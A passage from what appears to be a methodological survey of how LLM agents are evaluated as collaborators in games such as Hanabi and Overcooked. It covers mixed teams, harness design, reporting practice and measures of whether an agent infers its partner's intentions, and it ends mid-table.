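The gap is also the average amount by which mixed pairs fall short of a linear mix, which predicts a pair's score by averaging the two agents' self-play scores. For Ash and Birch, the linear mix predicts 19 points, but they average 9. The two readings of the gap agree because the predictions over the whole matrix average to the diagonal mean. The same comparison works for larger teams, whose scores don't fit in a two-way matrix. But the linear mix is only a convenient standard. If one careless player can ruin a game, even a pair that communicates perfectly will score closer to its weaker member's level than the linear mix predicts.

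Each agent appears in four of the six mixed cells, so the cells are not independent evidence. If Ash has an odd habit, it will affect all four of Ash's cells. Playing more games makes the result in each cell more precise, but only testing more agents can show whether the gap is typical.

### Mixed teams in Hanabi and ALEM

Ramesh and colleagues tested mixed teams in a version of Hanabi where the players had to keep their own notes on the game. Teams made up entirely of Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams made up entirely of o4-mini averaged 11.3. They then put one Grok-3-mini into teams of two to five players and filled the other seats with o4-mini. These mixed teams scored between the two uniform ones.

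In a team of $n$ players, Grok-3-mini has one seat, so the linear mix predicts a gain over the o4-mini teams of

$$\frac{1}{n}(14.9 - 11.3) = \frac{3.6}{n}$$

That is 1.8 points with two players and 0.7 with five, or about 1.2 on average over the four team sizes. Ramesh and colleagues put the gain at about 1.7 points when the stronger model takes a fifth of the turns. That share fits a five-player team, although the figure could be the average over all sizes. Either way, the mixed teams did better than the linear mix. The comparison is rough because it uses the same two averages for every team size, while uniform teams' scores vary with size.

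Grok-3-mini may have improved these teams without reading its teammates especially well. It consistently avoided losing lives in the researchers' other Hanabi tests, and a player who makes fewer mistakes raises the team's score regardless of who the other players are.

Tessera and colleagues got a less encouraging result in ALEM, the survival world that reports the reward for coordination separately. They built six mixed teams of three, each with a warrior, a forager and a miner, and compared each team's score with the average score of its three models in uniform teams. All six coordinated worse than this baseline, by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The table shows coordination scores as percentages of the available reward. The mixed scores in the first four rows were calculated from the published differences.

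| Warrior, forager, miner | Scores of the three models in uniform teams | Average | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B | 3.2, 9.5, 8.8 | 7.2 | 5.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B | 17.5, 4.2, 8.8 | 10.2 | 7.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6-27B | 17.5, 4.2, 7.2 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-27B | 4.2, 8.8, 7.2 | 6.7 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B | 17.5, 9.5, 8.8 | 11.9 | 5.0 |
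| Gemma-4-26B, Gemma-4-31B, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5, 8.8, 17.5 | 11.9 | 8.6 |

The last two teams use the same models in different roles. Moving Gemini from warrior to miner raised the score from 5.0 to 8.6. Roles matter a lot at this difficulty because an agent that attempts another role's task succeeds only 10% of the time. But even the better arrangement scored no higher than a uniform team of either Gemma model, so including Gemini brought no benefit.

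The Hanabi and ALEM results conflict less than they seem to. Ramesh and colleagues emphasise that their mixed Hanabi teams scored between the two uniform teams, and the first three ALEM teams in the table also scored between their weakest and strongest members. Tessera and colleagues count those three as failures only because they used the average as the standard. The results still differ by that standard, since the Hanabi teams beat the linear mix and all the ALEM teams fell short of it.

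Part of the explanation may be what each score measures. A Hanabi score reflects both individual play and coordination. In ALEM, the mixed teams gained 1.1 points on average on tasks that did not require coordination, and their total reward was only 0.8 points below the baseline.

The games also put different demands on the players. Hanabi's rules require every hint to be true and about particular cards, so a player can use it without knowing the giver's style. ALEM's agents write free messages, and some tasks require them to act in the same step. Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may have trouble aligning their communication styles, planning horizons, or actions. The Hanabi teams were also less mixed. In a five-player team, each o4-mini played with three other copies of itself, while most ALEM teams contained three models, none of which had a copy on the team.

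Both samples are small. The Hanabi experiment covers one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. In ALEM, five of the mixed teams played ten games each and the all-Gemma team played twenty. Gemini is in four of the six teams, and its own uniform score of 17.5 comes from ten games, with a 95% confidence interval of 13.5 to 21.5. If Gemini was lucky in those games, the baseline is too high for all four teams. The team that scored 5.0 also accounts for about a third of the total shortfall. Tessera and colleagues, too, treat their result as initial evidence.

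### Solving a maze with a copy or a stranger

Davidson and colleagues tested far more models (32) and included a solo condition, which makes it possible to tell whether a pair failed because the task was too hard. Each maze is a 6×6 grid. In the solo condition, the model sees either the whole maze or two maps, each with about half the squares hidden. In the paired condition, each agent gets one of the two maps, and they have to agree on every move. They can write to each other however they like for up to 50 turns. Another language model then works out which route they agreed on.

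The score is $(a-b)/a$, where $a$ is the length of the shortest route and $b$ is the remaining distance to the goal from the last valid position. If the shortest route takes eight steps and a pair stops two steps from the goal, the pair scores 0.75. A pair that ends further from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

Half of the models solved nearly every maze when they could see all of it. About a third did significantly worse with two partial maps. Almost all of them did worse when they had to work with a copy of themselves than when they worked alone. The drop was especially large in smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, such as GPT-5-nano. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of these drops may not apply to current ones.

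The procedure may explain some of this gap. A solo agent could review its whole route before submitting it, whereas a pair carried out each move as soon as both agents agreed to it. Davidson and colleagues think limits on turns or memory are unlikely to explain the drop. They found that pairs scored higher when they established common ground, for example by confirming where the start and goal were.

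A matrix of pairings needs both seat orders, because the score can depend on which model goes first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 sent the first message and 0.62 when GPT-4.1-mini did. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system, gave its position and asked for the information it was missing, but when it went second, it partly copied GPT-4.1-mini's vaguer style and planned only a few steps ahead.

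To see how much the opening mattered, the researchers replaced one of the agents partway through. A weak model that took over after a single message from o3 could do much better than if it had played from the start. Replacing a weak model with o3 helped less, and the longer the two weak models had been talking, the less it helped. A test in which the strong model always speaks first will therefore make the weak one look like a better collaborator than it is.

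Most mixed pairs scored no higher than the stronger model did with a copy of itself. A mixed pair could also score lower than the weaker model did with its own copy, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini did together. Grok-3-mini, by contrast, stayed close to its self-play score with weaker partners and challenged their wrong moves instead of giving in. Grok-3-mini was also the model that improved the Hanabi teams, so that result may have more to do with this model than with mixed teams in general.

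*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) uses the same maze task to study what partners should tell each other. An agent that announces only the move it prefers doesn't reveal how confident it is. The paper illustrates the problem with a yes-or-no puzzle. Alice has the first and third of three clues, Bob has the second, and the meaning of each later clue depends on the earlier ones. Alice's first clue makes her lean towards one answer. Bob's clue can weaken that preference but can't reverse it alone, so he repeats her answer, and she never learns what he knew. In a quarter of cases, they choose differently from someone who has all three clues, even if both reason perfectly. If they exchange exact probabilities instead, each message conveys everything they have worked out so far, and they reach the best answer.

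This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that events an agent rates at 70% happen about 70% of the time. When Shi and colleagues asked language models to state probabilities in the maze, the messages were often no more useful than naming a move. Performance improved consistently once they corrected the stated probabilities for bias. A mixed pair can therefore also fail when an agent understands its partner's message perfectly but gives it too much weight.

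### Trained populations

A population of trained agents gives the LLM agent a wider range of partners than a few language models can. One common method saves copies of an agent at different stages of training, which gives partners ranging from clumsy to skilled. Another rewards each agent for behaving differently from the rest. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups recorded games by type of strategy and generates new partners of each type. Sheng and Paleja (2026) object in *Beyond Partner Diversity* that no population can cover everything people do, and that an agent trained to cope with every partner may settle into a safe, fixed style.

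In *Towards Foresighted AI Cooperators with LLM-driven Decision-Time Planning*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) paired their agent, DTPAgent, in Overcooked with programs that imitate human players, agents from five reinforcement-learning methods, and three other LLM agents. DTPAgent uses the small model Qwen2.5-7B to predict the partner's next action and what will happen in the kitchen as a result. It simulates ten possible futures for each action it could take and chooses the action that led to the highest simulated score. DTPAgent generally did better with these partners than the competing agents did. It predicted the human imitators' next actions correctly 50% to 62% of the time, depending on the kitchen, compared with about 17% for random guesses.

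These results also depend on which cook the agent plays. In Forced Coordination, where the two cooks have different jobs, DTPAgent averaged 108 points with the human imitator when it played one cook and 54 when it played the other. Averaging the two scores would hide this difference.

The choice of partner pool also affects the ranking. When the competing agents served as partners, each played with all the others but not with itself. The best agent is then the only one that never plays with the best partner, so its average score is lower than it would be if all agents had the same partners. Using a fixed set of partners that are not being compared avoids this problem.

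### Simulated and real people

Language models can also play the part of people. *CollabBench* (2026) uses them this way in Overcooked and in a household game where two players find objects and bring them to one place. The researchers first had several language models play with prompts that gave them different personality traits, such as high anxiety or low openness. They grouped similar behaviour and had a model summarise each group as a player profile. Another model checked whether players using a profile reasoned and acted as it described, and the researchers kept the best profiles. In the final tests, DeepSeek-V3.1 played the partner using one of these profiles.

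With these profiles, teams needed 9.3% more steps in the household game and scored 23.1% less in Overcooked than in the ordinary versions of the games. The agents had trouble with these partners, but that doesn't show the partners were realistic, because badly designed partners would also make teams do worse.

To check that the results didn't depend on DeepSeek, the researchers also ran the household game with Qwen2.5-72B as the simulated player. Scores with the two simulators had a correlation of 0.821. This is reassuring about the choice of model, but both models could be wrong in similar ways about how an anxious person plays. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also one of the models under test and the judge of how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the agents were. It did not rate itself clearly above the others, but using a different model as judge would have removed the doubt about bias toward its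 own responses.

In a *CollabBench* study, 15 people played the household game with three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original, one trained to finish quickly, and one trained both to finish quickly and to treat its partner well. Both trained versions needed significantly fewer steps than the original. People rated the third version highest and described the one trained only for speed as efficient but cold. In the tests with simulated players, training for speed alone had made agents gradually stop communicating and play as though they were alone. An agent can evidently save a person time without collaborating much. Because the study used 15 people and a small model from 2024, it can't show how well people work with the strongest current models.

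Records of human play would allow a stricter check on simulated players. According to Ramesh and colleagues, AH2AC2 (Dizdarević and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,079 Hanabi games between people, with up to three players each. A researcher could compare a simulated player's moves with those people made in the same position. They could also train a model to imitate the human players, as Carroll and colleagues did in Overcooked, and use it as a partner. However, the model would imitate how people play with each other, and people may play differently with an LLM agent.

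Other studies with people have tested agents trained by reinforcement learning. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* includes an online study in a harder version of Overcooked, with two recipes and time limits on orders. Its agent keeps updating its guess about its partner's type of strategy, because people often change their approach during a game. The researchers report that it did better with new human partners than existing agents did. Sheng and Paleja recruited 30 people and formed teams of two people and one machine, which had to adapt to whatever the two people had already worked out. They report that teams performed better with their agent than with competing ones.

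These designs would work for LLM agents too, but it is hard to tell how much of a good score with a person is due to the agent. People notice when a partner keeps blocking the corridor or ignoring the onions, and they work around it. They also improve with practice, so someone who plays with several agents will tend to do best with the last one unless the researcher varies the order. It helps to record who adjusted, for example by counting how often each player gave way or dropped a task the other had started.

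## Building the interface and the agent's memory

People playing Hanabi look at each other's cards, listen to the hints and remember what they can. A language model has only the text that the harness puts in its prompt, so whoever writes the harness decides how much the agent has to work out for itself. Suppose Ana told Ben three turns ago which of his cards were 2s. The harness can repeat this in Ben's prompt every turn, add that his other cards can't be 2s, and include in Ana's prompt that Ben already knows which cards are 2s. Ana can then avoid repeating the hint without remembering it or thinking about what Ben knows, and a researcher who looks only at her moves may wrongly conclude that she did both.

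### What the harness decides

A prompt can describe the current position, the moves that led to it, or both. The moves matter more for reading intentions, because the position alone doesn't show Ben that Ana has just chosen to give him a hint.

Either the game engine or the model also has to work out what each hint logically implies. The engine can do this perfectly. The model retains nothing between calls, so the designer must also choose what, if anything, the harness sends it from earlier turns, such as a full transcript, a summary or the agent's own notes.

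A message channel can remove the need for inference. If Ana could write freely to Ben, she would tell him that he holds a red 1. Shared notes would have the same effect in Hanabi, since each player's notes may describe the other players' cards. The harness must therefore keep each player's notes private, even when one model plays every seat.

The harness also needs a rule for replies it can't carry out. It can ask again, end the game or choose a move itself. Asking again keeps clerical errors out of the score, while ending the game counts them as failures of play. Ramesh and colleagues found that GPT-4o occasionally chose invalid moves and that models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families sometimes replied in the wrong format, which made experiments fail. They advise calling the model again until it gives a valid reply or, if that doesn't work, rebuilding the game from its earlier moves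 and continuing from there.

Even the word "illegal" in a prompt can confuse a model. One of the study's prompts uses the label "Illegal Moves" for playing a card that doesn't fit, although the rules allow this, with the loss of a life. In a published example, a small Qwen model faced five empty stacks and concluded that every play was illegal because nobody had started a stack. It then told its partner which cards were 3s, although the partner held two 1s that could have been played. The model had misunderstood the game in other ways too, but the label probably added to its confusion.

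### Watson, Sherlock and Mycroft

Ramesh and colleagues built three harnesses to test how much such choices matter. Each of their 17 models played in teams of two, three, four and five, with the same model in every seat. Every model played ten games at each team size, using the same fixed set of random seeds, for a total of 40 games per model in each condition. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores can't show how well current models play.

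Watson is the basic condition. Its prompt lists the stacks, tokens, discards and visible hands, and everything hints have directly revealed about each player's cards. The researchers included what teammates know because agents without this information kept giving redundant hints. Watson doesn't explain the rules, so it partly tests whether a model already knows Hanabi.

In Sherlock, the engine also lists the colours and ranks that each card could still have, given the hints so far. The list doesn't account for discards, so the agent has to. The prompt explains the rules, gives strategy advice, states how many copies of each card the deck contains and tells the model to calculate probabilities before moving.

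Mycroft keeps the rules and the advice but requires the agent to track the game itself. The harness still gives the agent the direct facts about its own cards, but no longer supplies the engine's deductions or what teammates know. Instead, the agent receives a list of the moves since its last turn and writes down what every player can know about their own cards. On its next turn, it gets these notes back, along with the previous position and its reasons for its last move. The researchers chose notes because, in games of more than 30 turns, a complete record of earlier prompts and replies would not fit in the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once).

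Here is part of one hand under all three conditions, adapted from an example in the Mycroft prompt. Ben holds a red 2, a blue 4 and a white 2, and a teammate has just pointed out his 2s.

| Condition | Red 2 | Blue 4 | White 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | It is a 2 | Nothing | It is a 2 |
| Sherlock | It is a 2 of any colour | Any colour; rank 1, 3, 4 or 5 | It is a 2 of any colour |
| Mycroft | It is a 2 | Nothing, unless Ben works out that it isn't a 2 and writes this down | It is a 2 |

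Ana's prompt also changes. Under Watson and Sherlock, it shows Ben's cards and what he knows about them. Under Mycroft, it shows only the cards, so she has to rely on her notes to remember that he knows which ones are 2s.

Now suppose Ben plays the red 2. His other cards move one place to the left and he draws a new card on the right. The engine updates its lists automatically, but under Mycroft, Ben has to move his note "not a 2" from the second position to the first. If he forgets, the note will apply to his white 2. His teammates have to make the same correction in their own notes, and any of them can get it wrong.

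Of the three harnesses, only Mycroft gives the agent its partners' recent moves. The sample prompts for Watson and Sherlock don't list past moves, so Ben learns that his card is a 2, but not who told him or when. He can guess that a card someone hinted at is probably worth playing, but he can't consider what else that player could have done. A high score with Watson or Sherlock is therefore weak evidence that an agent can read the intention behind a particular hint.

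### How the models scored

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, generally averaged more than 13 points out of 25, even under Watson. The other models stayed below 10.

Under Watson, OpenAI's o3 did best in teams of two, three and four, and DeepSeek-R1 did best in teams of five. Under Sherlock, Grok-3-mini did best in teams of three (18.0 points) and four (17.4), but o3 beat it by half a point in teams of two. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points overall, and most scores fell as teams grew.

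Small differences in average score between the top models are weak evidence that one is better than another. If a model's scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 3 points, its average over ten games has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 points either way.

Ramesh and colleagues compared these results with 80,699 games that people had logged on BoardGameGeek, a website for board-game enthusiasts. About three-quarters of those games scored higher than the best models. Experienced players usually score about 18 to 23. The comparison may favor the models, because they kept their points after losing the last life, whereas people may have recorded such games as 0.

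Specialised programs also do better when they play with copies of themselves. Agents that search through possible continuations score more than 23. R3D2, an agent trained to play in teams of different sizes, scores at least 20 with two to four players and about 18 with five.

Moving from Watson to Sherlock helped reasoning models by different amounts. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 2.9, but o4-mini gained only 0.6 and did worse in teams of four and five. Almost all the other models lost points. The GPT-4.1 models lost 2.4 on average, Grok-3 lost 3.9 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 4.1.

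The researchers found that asking for probability calculations confused these models. The order of the reply may also have contributed to Sherlock's lower scores. In Watson, the model gives its reasoning and then rates every move, whereas in Sherlock it gives the ratings first, so a model that reasons in the reply itself has to rate the moves before thinking about them. Ramesh and colleagues noticed that bad early ratings misled GPT-4.1, and they suggest putting the reasoning first. Until someone tests that order, Sherlock's lower scores don't show that extra information hurts these models.

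The harness changed how models played as well as their scores. Under Watson, o4-mini discarded only when the team had run out of information tokens, but under Sherlock it discarded more freely. Its reluctance to discard under Watson therefore can't be taken as a general trait of the model.

### Four prompts and one deal

Sherlock adds several things to Watson at once, so the main results can't show which addition helped. A smaller experiment separates some of them by having Grok-3-mini play the same five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts. One prompt, from the earlier benchmark *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), also includes rules, advice and a list of each card's possible identities.

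| Prompt | Average score over ten games |
|---|---|
| Watson | 12.2 |
| Yao and colleagues | 14.5 |
| The same prompt without the possible identities | 15.4 |
| Sherlock | 16.1 |

Removing the deductions didn't lower the score. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that the agent had made little use of them, so they added the instruction to calculate probabilities. The rules and advice may therefore explain more of the gain over Watson than the deductions do.

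This small experiment used one model and one shuffled deck. One of the Watson games ended early with 3 points, and without it the Watson average would be 13.2. Since a single game can move an average by a whole point, the gaps of 0.9 and 0.7 between the better prompts could easily be chance. Repeating one deal shows how much the model's play varies, but not whether the prompts would rank the same way on other deals.

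A harness can also let the model think several times before each move. When Grok-3-mini proposed five moves and then chose among them, its Watson score rose by 1.5 points on average in teams of three to five. Its two-player Watson score and its Sherlock score barely changed. A comparison between models should therefore allow each the same number of attempts, or at least report how many each had.

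In a more elaborate version, five copies of the model had separate jobs, such as finding safe discards, and a sixth chose the move. One of the five studied past moves and guessed what teammates had intended. This was the study's most direct attempt to use intentions, but it made two-player games erratic. One game reached 23 points while a few others ended below 10, and the researchers removed that role from two-player teams.

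### What agents lose by keeping their own notes

Four of the strongest models also played under Mycroft. Averaged over the four team sizes, they scored lower than under Sherlock, by about 1.2 points for o3, 2.1 for Grok-3-mini, and 3.7 each for o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The ranking therefore depends partly on whether the model has to keep track of the game itself. The mixed-team experiment used Mycroft, so Grok-3-mini may have strengthened the o4-mini teams partly by keeping better notes.

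Ramesh and colleagues had o4-mini compare these two models' notes from five-player games with the engine's correct lists and rate their overall quality. Grok-3-mini's notes scored 0.46 and o4-mini's 0.25, apparently out of 1. o4-mini evidently didn't favour its own notes, but using a language model as the judge adds an avoidable source of error. The notes list possible colours and ranks, so a short program could compare them with the engine's lists and count the mistakes exactly.

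The losses under Mycroft measure more than memory. The agent loses the engine's deductions and the information about what teammates know, but it gains the list of recent moves and has to produce a much longer reply. To isolate the effect of having to track the game, a researcher could add the same list of moves to Sherlock. A further condition could provide correct notes but require the agent to update them, which would show whether mistakes do harm mainly by building up over many turns.

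The larger prompts also required more computation. With a 4-billion-parameter model that the researchers had fine-tuned on Hanabi, Mycroft used about twice as much input text per turn as Sherlock and 31% more output.

### DeepSeek-R1 in three harnesses

Three studies tested DeepSeek-R1 and reported headline scores of 6, 14.2 and 30. The 30, from *LLM-HANABI* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), is on a 100-point scale. Every minimum and maximum score in that paper's results is a multiple of 4, as it would be if scores out of 25 had been multiplied by four. If so, 30 corresponds to 7.5 out of 25.

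The team sizes differ too: the 6 and the 14.2 are two-player scores, while the 30 comes from teams of five. Yao and colleagues report 6.0 points with two players, 16.0 with three, 11.3 with four and 13.0 with five. The table sets the other two studies' figures beside their scores for teams of the same size:

| Players | Study | DeepSeek-R1's score out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yao and colleagues | 6.0 |
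| 2 | Ramesh and colleagues, Watson | 14.2 |
| 5 | Yao and colleagues | 13.0 |
| 5 | Liang and colleagues | About 7.5 |

The gap between the two-player scores is more likely due to a small number of games than to too little information in the prompt. The prompt with the lower score contains more information than Watson does, and Grok-3-mini did better with it. Ramesh and colleagues point out that the SPIN-Bench paper gives neither the number of Hanabi games nor the seeds, but its averages are consistent with very few games. Of the 36 Hanabi averages for nine models, 35 are multiples of 0.2, as they would be if each came from five games. The exception is DeepSeek-R1's 11.3, and all four of that model's averages would fit three games per team size. With so few games, one or two early defeats could account for a score of 6.

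Invalid replies may have contributed. Yao and colleagues allow ten retries after an illegal move, and a model that uses them all loses automatically. In tests by Ramesh and colleagues, some models, including DeepSeek models, sometimes gave badly formatted replies, so the same weakness could end a game in one harness but only delay it in another.

The rules seem to differ in the five-player comparison. The prompt from Liang and colleagues gives each player five cards instead of the standard four, which leaves 25 cards in the deck rather than 30. DeepSeek-R1's games lasted 26 rounds on average, and a round is presumably one player's turn, because 26 turns for each of five players would be impossible with that deck. Four of the 14 models that Liang and colleagues tested averaged 26 rounds and none averaged more, which would fit a cap on game length. Most models in the 17-model study averaged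 more than 60 turns under Watson. A team that has only 26 turns and uses some of them for hints can't build very high stacks.

Their harness also differs in giving the agent the last ten moves but no list of legal moves. Players must explain the hints they give and receive, so that the researchers can score the players' theory of mind. They must also enter a hint's rank as a number from 0 to 4, although the cards are numbered 1 to 5, so a model that means to point out 1s might enter the wrong number.

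The three setups differ in so many ways that their results can't show which harness makes Hanabi hardest, let alone how well DeepSeek-R1 reads its partners. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same version of the model in each harness, with the same deals, team size, hand size and rule for ending the game.

### What a report must disclose

Other researchers can interpret a score only if they know how the harness produced it. A report should include:

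- **The full prompts**, with a complete example from the middle of a game. Ramesh and colleagues published theirs, which revealed that Watson's instructions specified two different reply formats. The models all followed the second, so the slip did little harm, but a summary of the prompt would have hidden it.
- **The model's settings**, including its exact version, the temperature (which controls how random its replies are) and how much reasoning it may do. Liang and colleagues set the temperature to 0.7. Ramesh and colleagues used each model's default and set reasoning effort to high where they could, with a limit of 20,000 tokens for two Gemini models.
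- **What passes between turns and between players**: who writes the notes, who can read them, and whether players can send messages.
- **Invalid replies**: how many each model gave, how many retries it had, and how many games ended or restarted because of them.
- **The rules of the game as played**, including the hand size, any limit on turns, the maximum score and the points a team keeps when it loses.
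- **The number of games and the seeds** for each team size, with the spread of scores as well as the average.
- **Complete logs** of prompts and replies, so that others can check whether an agent misread its partner or never received the information it needed.

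## Measuring whether the agent infers the partner's intention

Even a complete log shows only what an agent received, wrote and did. When Ben plays his red card, he may have worked out why Ana pointed to it, or he may play every card that somebody hints at. To find out which, a researcher can ask the agent during play what its partner wants, ask it to predict the partner's next action, or give it a scripted partner and compare the agent's estimate of the partner's intention with the script.

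These measures differ mainly in where the correct answer comes from. Researchers usually check an agent's answer about its partner's intention against the partner's own account. They can check a prediction against what the partner does next. If the partner is scripted, they already know its plan.

### Asking both players about a hint

Liang and colleagues, whose Hanabi scores appeared in the comparison of harnesses, designed their benchmark to ask about hints as the game goes on:

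1. The player giving a hint writes down the reason for it. The researchers treat this rationale as the hint's true intention.
2. In the same reply, the hinter predicts how the receiver will interpret the hint.
3. On the receiver's turn, the prompt repeats the hint and asks why the other player gave it. The receiver states its interpretation and chooses a move.
4. After the game, another language model acts as judge and rates how well the statements match, from 0 to 10. The match between the rationale and the interpretation is the first-order score. The match between the interpretation and the hinter's prediction is the second-order score.

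Suppose Ana writes that she wants Ben to play his red card but expects him to think she is only telling him its colour. Ben writes that Ana wants him to play it. The first-order score is high because Ben understood Ana's intention, but the second-order score is low because she expected him to misunderstand it.

Liang and colleagues tested 14 models from 2024 and 2025 in five-player games, with 30 to 50 games per model. Here are six of the results, all on a 100-point scale:

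| Model | Game score | First-order score | Second-order score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.5 | 62.0 | 20.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.2 | 81.7 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.6 | 72.6 | 54.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 28.3 | 84.5 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.6 | 83.8 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30.0 | 87.1 | 68.3 |

Every model scored higher on the first-order measure than on the second-order one. But a first-order score of 80 is hard to interpret without a baseline. If Ben writes "she wanted me to know about my red card", his answer will partly match almost any reason for a hint about red. A researcher could measure the baseline by giving the judge mismatched pairs, each with the rationale for one hint and the interpretation of another. If those pairs scored 60, a score of 80 would be much weaker evidence that the agent had inferred its partner's intention.

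### Does first-order inference matter more?

Across the 14 models, game scores correlated more strongly with first-order scores (0.76) than with second-order scores (0.58). Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner's intention matters more for collaboration than predicting how the partner will interpret one's own.

The published averages for the 14 models reproduce both correlations, so each data point is a model, and the hundreds of games behind the averages don't make the sample any larger. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ across $n$ models is

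$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

With 14 models, the intervals are 0.38 to 0.92 for the first-order correlation and 0.07 to 0.85 for the second-order one. Their overlap doesn't settle whether the correlations differ, because both use the same models and game scores. A test that allows for this gives a p-value of about 0.11. The data therefore favour the researchers' conclusion but don't establish it.

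The second-order score may also be less precise, because it depends on what the receiver writes as well as on the hinter's prediction. Random error in a measure weakens its correlation with other variables.

Even a clear difference would not show that better inference caused the higher game scores, because the stronger models may be better at everything, as in *LLM-Coordination*. The game scores fall into two groups, with six models between 3 and 8 and eight between 19 and 30, so the correlations largely reflect the contrast between weak and strong players. Llama-3.3-70B beat Qwen3-30B on both theory-of-mind measures but had little more than a third of its game score, so something other than reading hints must explain that gap.

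A better test would keep the model the same and change only what it knows about its partner. *TOM2VEC* (Sivakumaran, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) did this in three Overcooked kitchens. Telling an agent built on Qwen3-8B what its partner intended and would do next raised its average score from 94.7 to 117.7. Some of the gain may have come simply from avoiding collisions, since the agent knew its partner's exact next action. Still, the experiment gives a practical estimate of how many points the agent lost by not having this information.

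The same approach could test the claim about Hanabi. Researchers would tell receivers the hinter's real reason for each hint in one condition, and tell hinters how the receiver would interpret each possible hint in another. The larger gain in score would show which kind of knowledge the team lacked more.

### Predicting the partner's next action

Predictions are easier to check because they can be compared with the partner's next move. In an early example, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers asked GPT-4 to predict the other player's choice in a repeated coordination game, both when it was playing and when it was observing a game between two others.

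Sivakumaran and colleagues asked agents three multiple-choice questions at sampled moments in Overcooked. The agents had to predict the partner's next action, identify the partner's current subtask, such as fetching a plate, and infer what the partner believed the agent was trying to do. The last question requires second-order theory of mind. Each question had six options, and the researchers used 300 samples of each. They took the correct answer to the first question from the partner's next move and got the other answers by asking the partner.

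The untrained Qwen3-8B agent correctly inferred the partner's next action 55.3% of the time, the partner's subtask 53.0% and the partner's belief 41.7%, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. Training the agent to predict a compressed form of its partner's reasoning raised these figures to 64.0%, 62.3% and 52.3%.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, though. If cooks spend half their time walking east, an agent that always answers "east" scores 50%. An agent may also do well by predicting what it would do in the partner's place, which works best when the partner is a copy of it. The usual prompt in this study gives an agent the map and its own past actions, but not its partner's, so much of the accuracy probably comes from where the partner is standing and what it is holding. A stronger baseline would be a program that predicts from the current state of the game alone. If an agent that can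 also see the partner's past moves does better than this program, that is better evidence that it is reading the partner's behaviour.

Qwen3-8B's replies in this study were partly random, so the same partner might act differently if the game were rerun from the same position. This also limits how accurate predictions can be. Running the partner 20 times from each position would show how often the best possible prediction would be right.

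An agent can predict an action correctly while misunderstanding the reason for it. If the plates and the onions are both to the east, a partner going for either will step east. The agent can also identify the right goal but predict the wrong next step, because the partner takes the other of two equally short routes. Predictions are therefore most useful when different intentions lead to different actions.

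### Comparing the estimate with a known plan

A scripted partner avoids these ambiguities. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of times the agent names the right plan. But accuracy doesn't measure the agent's confidence, which matters when it must decide whether to commit or wait for more evidence.

The logarithmic score takes confidence into account. If the agent gives probability $p_n(z_n)$ to the partner's true plan $z_n$ on occasion $n$, its average score over $N$ occasions is

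$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p_n(z_n)$$

An agent gets the best possible score, 0, only by being certain and correct every time. Suppose a partner is heading for the left or the right pot, and the researcher stops the game ten times to ask the agent which one. Three agents each name the correct pot eight times out of ten, but with different levels of confidence. A fourth always says the chances are even.

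| Confidence in each answer | Correct answers | Average logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for each pot | No preference | −0.69 |
| 55% | 8 of 10 | −0.64 |
| 80% | 8 of 10 | −0.50 |
| 99% | 8 of 10 | −0.93 |

The agent that reports 80% confidence scores best because it is right 80% of the time. The agent that reports 99% is just as accurate but scores worse than the one with no preference, because it loses 4.6 points for each of its two mistakes. A partner relying on that agent in a kitchen would be better off if the agent had reported no preference.

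The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, so an agent gets the best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes. However, a single probability of 0 for the true plan makes the average infinitely bad. To avoid this, researchers can set a minimum probability, such as 1%, before they see the results, or use the squared error, which is also a proper scoring rule.

An agent can also get a poor score because it has seen too little evidence. With a script, the researcher can calculate how confident an ideal observer would be. For a partner that has taken actions $a_1, \dots, a_t$ in states $s_1, \dots, s_t$, Bayes' rule gives

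$$P(z \mid a_{1:t}, s_{1:t}) \propto P(z)\prod_{k=1}^{t} P(a_k \mid s_k, z)$$

Suppose a partner steps towards its chosen pot 80% of the time and away from it 20% of the time, and the two pots are equally likely at the start. After two steps to the left, the probability that it is heading for the left pot is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. After one step each way, it is back to 50%, and an agent that confidently names the right pot at that point is just lucky. (Goel and colleagues use the same kind of update to track a partner's current skill.)

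*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) shows why the ideal observer matters. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek played the prisoner's dilemma against five scripted opponents, with 50 games of 30 rounds against each. In each round, the model saw the last ten rounds and reasoned about its move. The researchers cut off its reasoning after each sentence, asked it which of the five opponents it was facing, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer.

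| Opponent's script | Correct before reasoning | Correct after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
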